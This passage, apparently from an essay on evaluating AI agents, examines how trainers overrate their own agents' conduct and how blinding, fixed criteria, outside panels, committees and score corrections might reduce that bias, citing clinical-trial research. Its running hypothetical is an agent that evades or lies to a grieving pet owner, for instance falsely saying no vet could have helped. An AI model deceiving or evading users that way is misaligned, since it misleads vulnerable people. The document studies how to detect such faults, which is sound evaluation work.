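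The same group found similar results for other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales, the outcome most like a conduct rating. If scores for single exchanges had a standard deviation of two points, the exaggeration would be roughly half a point. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* puts the exaggeration at about 27% in trials that measured the time until some event. In a few unusual trials, which compared a drug taken by mouth with the same drug given into a vein, unblinded assessors favoured the comparison treatment. They may have trusted the older method more. If so, the bias depends on what the assessor believes, and a trainer who has grown tired of correcting her agent could judge it too harshly.

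Other research has found no effect from blinding assessors. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. For outcomes that needed an observer's judgement, the ratio of the odds ratios was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. Hróbjartsson was one of the researchers, so the conflicting findings don't come from rival groups. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.00 for harms from medicines.

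Both these studies compared different trials, and other differences between the trials may have hidden an effect. The 21 paired trials avoid most of that problem because both assessors judged the same patients, but they are few and unusual, and each had some possible source of distortion. In some, for instance, one assessor may have seen the wound and the other only a photograph. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds and drew what seems a fair conclusion, that unblinded assessors probably do overestimate benefits by a modest amount.

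Trainers might be more biased than these assessors, because a trainer has usually put far more work into her agent than an assessor has put into a drug. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear link between an assessor's involvement in a trial and the size of the bias, but the 21 trials they studied are too few to rule one out.

Pitre and colleagues note that blinding costs money and complicates a clinical trial. Blinding the raters of an AI agent should cost much less, because they read text rather than meet patients.

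Even perfect blinding removes only a trainer's favouritism towards her own agent. If she overlooks or approves of an agent's silence about the vet, she will do the same when she doesn't know which agent she is judging, so an agent trained to match her judgments keeps part of its advantage.

### When the trainer recognises her agent

A trainer may recognize her agent's replies from their phrasing alone. Trials of psychological treatments have a similar problem, since patients can reveal their treatment by mentioning ideas they learned in therapy. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 such trials from leading journals. The researchers reported blinding the assessors in 44 trials, but explained how they maintained the blinding in only 27 of those. Most often, they asked patients not to mention their treatment.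 In two trials, they recorded the interviews so that if an assessor learned which treatment a patient had received, a new assessor could rate a recording with the clues removed.

A team could remove clues to an agent's identity from its replies by having a model rewrite all the replies in one plain style. But the rewriting may also add or remove tact, which is part of what the raters are judging. For tasks in which the agent acts instead of talking, the team could give raters a bare list of what it did, such as which files it opened and whom it emailed, which loses less of what they need to judge.

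Researchers often test blinding by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, one of three assessors answered "I do not know" every time, and another tended to guess that patients had received the real treatment whether or not they had. A trainer who claims every good reply as her own agent's would make the same kind of error as that second assessor, so a team should count her wrong claims as well as her right ones.

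A deeper problem, O'Keeffe points out, is that guesses mix recognition with hunches about what works. An assessor may guess that a patient had the new treatment simply because he got better. A trainer may likewise guess that a reply is her agent's because she thinks it is good. To avoid this, the team could ask her to pick out her agent's replies to questions with no moral content, such as how to wash a dog. If she can, she can probably also recognize its replies among the hundred exchanges, and the team should not describe her rating as blind.

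### Fixing the criteria before training

Before training begins, the trainer can write down what she will count as good conduct, with an example reply for each of several scores. Personnel psychologists call this a behaviourally anchored rating scale. For the owner who asks whether he could have saved his dog, it might look like this:

| Score | Example reply |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tells him that no vet could have helped, which is false |
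| 5 | Says nothing false, but avoids the question each time he asks |
| 7 | Comforts him first, and answers honestly when he asks again |
| 9 | Tells him gently that earlier treatment might have helped, and why the signs were easy to miss |

The examples limit favouritism because a trainer who wants to give an evasive reply a 9 has to argue that it is more like the last row than the second. They can also help her catch some selected error, because she is more likely to notice her agent avoiding a question after she has written "avoids the question each time he asks".

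The date of the criteria matters because standards can drift, as they did in the apple-farm study. A trainer who writes her criteria after seeing a thousand gentle evasions may score one at 9 without meaning to cheat. A colleague should therefore keep the original criteria. If the trainer learns something during training that justifies a change, she can amend them, explain why, and publish the score under both versions.

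Written criteria do not resolve the problem of a trainer sharing values with the agent she trained, but they make it easier to see. If a trainer's table ranks one reply above another, an outside reader can object to that ranking before anyone scores an agent.

Writing good examples takes days, and they can only cover conduct that somebody foresaw. The trainer might also train the agent on the table of examples. An agent that has learned to give a 9-scoring answer about a dead dog may still be evasive when a woman asks whether she missed the signs of her mother's stroke.

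### Letting someone else choose the situations

Having someone else write the test can reveal faults the trainer might miss, because she tends to test what she thought of during training. Suppose her agent evades the question in 30% of conversations about preventable deaths, but only two of her hundred test situations concern such deaths. She has a 49% chance of seeing no evasion. If the other person's test includes 20 such situations, that chance falls below one in a thousand.

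Someone other than the trainer should choose the test conversations. That person should know what the agent is for but should not see the training examples, and the trainer should not see the test until training is over. This helps catch errors that survived training because they occur in situations the trainer never tested, and it prevents her from picking conversations in which her agent does well. It does not change how she scores the answers, so a trainer who considers evasive answers tactful will approve them in more situations.

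A test gives less protection against a trainer's bias if she reuses it after retraining the agent in response to the results, because the test has then become part of the training. Each final rating therefore needs new situations. The person who writes them can also bias the test against the agent by filling it with traps that no user would set. A mixture of ordinary and tempting situations, scored separately, would let readers see whether the agent fails often or only under pressure.

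### Counting acts instead of giving an impression

Raters can answer specific yes-or-no questions about each exchange instead of giving a single score for conduct. Did the agent say anything false? Did it answer what the owner asked? If he mentioned another sick animal, did it tell him to see a vet? A trainer's fondness for the agent influences these answers less than it influences an overall score.

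Yes-or-no verdicts still leave some room for bias. The verdicts in the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied were also yes or no, and knowledge of the treatment still biased them. When an act is rare, excusing even a few instances greatly changes its reported rate. If an agent lies in four exchanges out of a hundred and the trainer excuses two of the lies as figures of speech, the reported rate falls from 4% to 2%.

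Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Agent-as-a-Judge* that experts can disagree even when the requirements sound concrete. Three experts judged the work of three coding agents against 365 requirements, such as saving images in a certain folder at a certain resolution. Any two experts disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the verdicts. The first round took them an estimated 58 hours in total, and they needed another 28.5 to reach a consensus through discussion. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others from different ways of resolving an ambiguity.

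The scores also depended on the rule for combining the verdicts. The two best agents met about 44% of the requirements when each one counted separately, but about 29% when a requirement counted only if the agent had also met those it depended on. A team judging moral conduct has to make a similar choice, such as whether an honest answer still counts if it comes after three evasions. The team should choose the rule before anyone knows which one would give the agent a higher score.

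These experts judged software, so the study offers little evidence about how well people could count moral acts. Evaluators would probably agree more easily on "Did it say anything false?" than on "Did it leave him with a false impression?", but the second question is the one the trainer's agent fails. A list can also miss what matters most in a conversation. A cold reply that answers every question truthfully would pass all three checks above. A count therefore works best alongside an overall score, so that the team can reread the exchanges where the two differ widely.

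### Giving the final rating to people who took no part

Even a careful trainer may be the wrong person to give the final score. Raters who never worked on the agent have no training decisions of their own to defend. They can also notice errors in her judgment that affected which behavior she selected, unless they make the same errors.

*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined trials with a similar division of labour. The local investigators knew which drug each patient was taking, while central reviewers, most of them reportedly blinded, assessed the same outcomes separately. The local investigators exaggerated the drugs' effect on how long patients went without their cancer growing, but only by about 5%. They did not exaggerate the effect on how many patients' tumours shrank.

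Independent raters may make little difference when everyone follows detailed rules. Cancer trials usually apply published rules about how much a tumour must grow or shrink, but nobody has comparable rules for judging tact. The tumour rules may be one reason the bias in the trials was so small, though the researchers did not test this.

The results may also understate the problem. Among reports of trials that used both kinds of assessor, only 62% gave both results for cancer growth and 54% for tumour shrinkage. If trial teams tended to leave out the larger disagreements, the published results would make the assessors appear to agree more than they did. A team that rates its agent twice should promise in advance to publish both ratings.

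Keeping raters separate from trainers takes some daily discipline. In the trials O'Keeffe reviewed, researchers placed assessors in a different building from the therapists, or asked the assessors to leave meetings before anyone discussed treatments. A small company could at least keep its raters out of the channel where the trainers celebrate a new version. Otherwise the raters may come to favour the version the lead prefers, as the employees in the hiring experiment did.

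Outsiders know less than the trainer about the agent and what users have told it. The trainer should therefore supply facts and report faults, but others should choose what the raters see and set the score.

### Panels with different moral views

Outside raters judge the agent by their own values instead of the trainer's, so if they all think alike, the panel only replaces one bias with another. A panel should include people who disagree about the questions the agent will face. The organisers can find them by giving candidates moral dilemmas and choosing people whose answers differ.

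Random recruitment is a poor way to get a range of moral views on a small panel. If one person in five holds a particular view, a random panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a panel of ten has an 11% chance. It is safer to deliberately recruit people who hold each view and report each group's scores separately.

Panel members should score alone before discussing the case. Discussion helps catch mistakes, such as when one member points out a sentence the others skipped, but it can also pull a minority towards the majority when neither side is mistaken. If members keep their scores from before and after the discussion, with a reason for any change, readers can tell corrected mistakes from shifts towards the majority.

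A varied panel also helps with selected error, because people with different moral priorities notice different problems. For example, someone who cares mainly about harm may ask whether the owner has another dog. A varied panel helps less with faults that nearly everyone misses. Panelists with different ethics can still miss the same faults because they share a language, an education and a tendency to be swayed by fluent prose.

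### Review by a committee

In many firms, a committee of senior managers reviews supervisors' ratings. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, cite a survey in which more than half of firms had such a committee. Supervisors explain their ratings to the committee, which compares them with other supervisors' ratings and changes any ratings it finds unconvincing.

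Grabner and colleagues studied 952 supervisors at an international professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. Supervisors who showed signs of inflating their subordinates' ratings received lower ratings themselves. Those who distinguished more sharply between strong and weak subordinates were more likely to be promoted. A company could likewise count it against trainers if they persistently overrate their own agents.

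This is evidence that committees can punish leniency, but it doesn't show that the final ratings were right. The firm had no independent measure of what each employee deserved, and its committee could have mistaken accurate ratings of an unusually good team for leniency. The evidence also comes from a single company, where supervisors were rating people's work rather than moral conduct. When trainers judge moral conduct, one who is right but alone in their view may also learn to keep quiet.

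How much a review committee reduces bias depends largely on what it reads. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials in which a committee reviewed the unblinded doctors' verdicts, because such committees often know the first verdict or look only at the cases the doctors reported. A committee that reads only the exchanges a trainer marked as bad can correct marks her agent didn't deserve, but it will never find a fault that she missed. It should instead draw exchanges at random, including some that she scored 9 or 10, and score them before it sees her marks. This takes longer and makes the committee more like a panel of independent raters.

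### Asking for a prediction

A trainer can give two numbers, her own score and the average she expects from independent raters. Suppose she gives a 9 and the raters average a 6. If she predicted the 6, she expected the disagreement and can explain why she thinks they are wrong or what they don't know. If she predicted a 9, the disagreement surprised her, and she has a reason to look for something she missed. The prediction therefore helps to show whether she scored the agent highly because it shares her values or because she made an error, though she may also be wrong about how many people share her values.

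The hiring experiment provides some indirect evidence about accuracy. Managers who earned more for matching the experts' average were in effect predicting it. They overrated their own choice by less than half as much, though they did not become more accurate about every employee. However, the people who folded origami predicted others' opinions badly, which is a reason for doubt.

Predictions take almost no effort, and a trainer who makes them for several agents builds up a record. If she predicts too high every time, she and her colleagues can take that into account. Paying trainers is riskier, because a trainer who earns money by matching the crowd has a reason to report the crowd's opinion as her own. The team should therefore reward only the prediction, not her moral judgement.

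### Warning raters about the bias

Telling trainers that people overrate what they made takes even less effort, but it probably won't help much. When researchers warned language models that favour their own text or that of their student models, the warnings barely helped. People may respond better because they can remember a warning and feel embarrassed. But someone who has read both sides already feels fair, so a warning may not show her that she weighed them unevenly.

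A trainer who takes a warning about bias seriously still cannot tell how much to adjust her scores. She may take two points off an agent she had judged correctly. It would probably help more to give her a specific task, such as writing down the worst thing a critic could say about each reply before she scores it. That might reveal some faults she had overlooked, but it would not change what she approves of.

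### Subtracting the average gap

If trainers in a cross-rating study score their own agents 2 points too high on average, subtracting 2 from every trainer's score corrects the average for a similar group, but it can be badly wrong for an individual trainer.

Suppose four trainers each give their own agent a 9, and their gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 4 points, which average 2. The last two columns show how far each score is from the one the trainer should have given, based on her leniency and the agent's merit.

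| Trainer's gap | Score without the gap | Corrected score | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | +4 | +2 |

The correction reduces the average error from 2 points to zero. But the trainer who judged her agent fairly now has a score 2 points too low, and the most biased trainer's score is still 2 points too high. If gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the correction makes scores less accurate for about one in six trainers, those whose gap is below 1 point.

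A correction based on each trainer's own record does better, provided it doesn't trust that record too much. Her measured gap contains noise, so the best estimate lies between it and the group's average:

estimated gap = average gap + w × (her measured gap − average gap), where w = s_g² / (s_g² + s_m²)

Here s_g is the standard deviation of trainers' true gaps, and s_m is the standard error of an individual trainer's measured gap. With a single round of ratings in a group of four, as in the earlier calculation, s_m was about 1.35 points. If s_g is 1, then w is about 0.35. A trainer whose measured gap was 4 points would have an estimated gap of 2.7, so if she gave her next agent a 9, it would be adjusted to 6.3. With more ratings, s_m shrinks and her measured gap gets more weight.

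The correction also produces wrong scores at the ends of the scale. A trainer can't overrate an agent that deserves a 10, but the subtraction would still turn its 10 into an 8. Trainers who know about the correction may raise their scores to cancel it.

The subtraction also doesn't separate the causes of the gap. If 0.7 of the 2 points come from moral views that the outsiders don't hold, the subtraction treats those views as a mistake. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* says that in medical research, no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered the data. That may be too pessimistic for a trainer with a long record of cross-rated scores, but a corrected score is still a guess about what score an independent rater would have given. When the agent matters enough, it is better to have an independent rater score it.

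### Which methods address which cause

| Method | Favouritism | Selected error | Value agreement | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding the trainer | Removes it, unless she recognises her agent | Leaves it | Leaves it | Clinical trials |
| Criteria fixed before training | Reduces it | Reduces it for faults the criteria name | Makes it visible | Reasoning |
| Situations chosen by someone else | Leaves it | Exposes faults she never tested | Leaves it | Reasoning |
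| Counting specified acts | Reduces it | Reduces it for acts on the list | Makes some of it visible | Reasoning; software tests show its limits |
| Final rating by outsiders | Removes the trainer's own | Removes the part they don't share | Replaces her values with theirs | Cancer trials, where the benefit was small |
| Panel with different moral views | Removes the trainer's own | Reduces it further | Makes it visible | Reasoning |
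| Review committee | Discourages it | Little effect unless it rereads exchanges | Little effect | One firm |
| Predicting the outsiders' score | May reduce it | Helps to reveal it | Helps to identify it | Hiring experiment, indirectly |
| Warning the trainer | Little effect | Leaves it | Leaves it | Language models, where it mostly failed |
| Subtracting the average gap | Corrects the group's average only | Corrects the group's average only | Wrongly treats it as error | Arithmetic |

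No method in the table removes a fault that both trainers and outsiders overlook. Following up on what happened to the people the agent dealt with offers the best chance of finding such a fault, but it takes longer than any rating.

### A procedure for a small team

A team of four or five people with one agent can combine the cheaper methods:

1. Before training, the trainer writes her criteria, with example replies for several scores and a short list of acts to count. A colleague keeps a dated copy.
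2. Someone outside the team writes 40 situations and keeps them secret until training ends.
3. That person runs the agent, the model it started from and another developer's agent through all 40, removes the names and shuffles the replies.
4. The trainer scores the replies, says which she thinks are her agent's, and predicts the outsiders' average.
5. Ten people who took no part in the training, chosen for their different moral views, score the same replies alone.
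6. The trainer and two of the outsiders reread the exchanges on which they differ most, with a neutral list of what each reply left out. They record any change of mind next to the first score.
7. The team publishes the outsiders' scores as the main result, shows how they were spread, and gives the trainer's score separately with her reasons.

At two minutes a reply, each rater needs about four hours, so the ten outsiders need about 40 hours in total. A team that can't spare that much time should cut situations before it cuts raters, since extra exchanges don't make up for a narrow panel. It should also decide beforehand which acts, such as claiming to have consulted a vet, will stop a release regardless of the average score.

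### A study with many trainers

With more trainers, researchers could find out which of these methods work. They might recruit 72 people and have each train an agent from the same starting model. In 18 groups of four, the trainers would rate their own agent and the other three in their group. Nine groups, chosen at random, would use criteria they had fixed before training, and the other nine would give an overall impression. Everybody would also rate the same two neutral agents, and members of a separate panel would divide the work of rating all the agents.

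If ratings contain a point of noise and trainers' gaps also vary by a point, such a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a method that cut the average gap from 2 points to 1. It would probably miss a method that cut the gap by a quarter. The researchers should test one method at a time, or vary two independently, because they could not tell which method had helped if they introduced them all at once.

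Researchers should also check whether a smaller gap means better judgement. Trainers who learn to copy the panel would close the gap without noticing anything new in their agents' replies. The researchers could plant exchanges with a known fault, such as a false claim about a vet, and count how many each trainer finds in her own agent's replies and in other people's. A method that works should help her find more of the faults in her own agent's replies.
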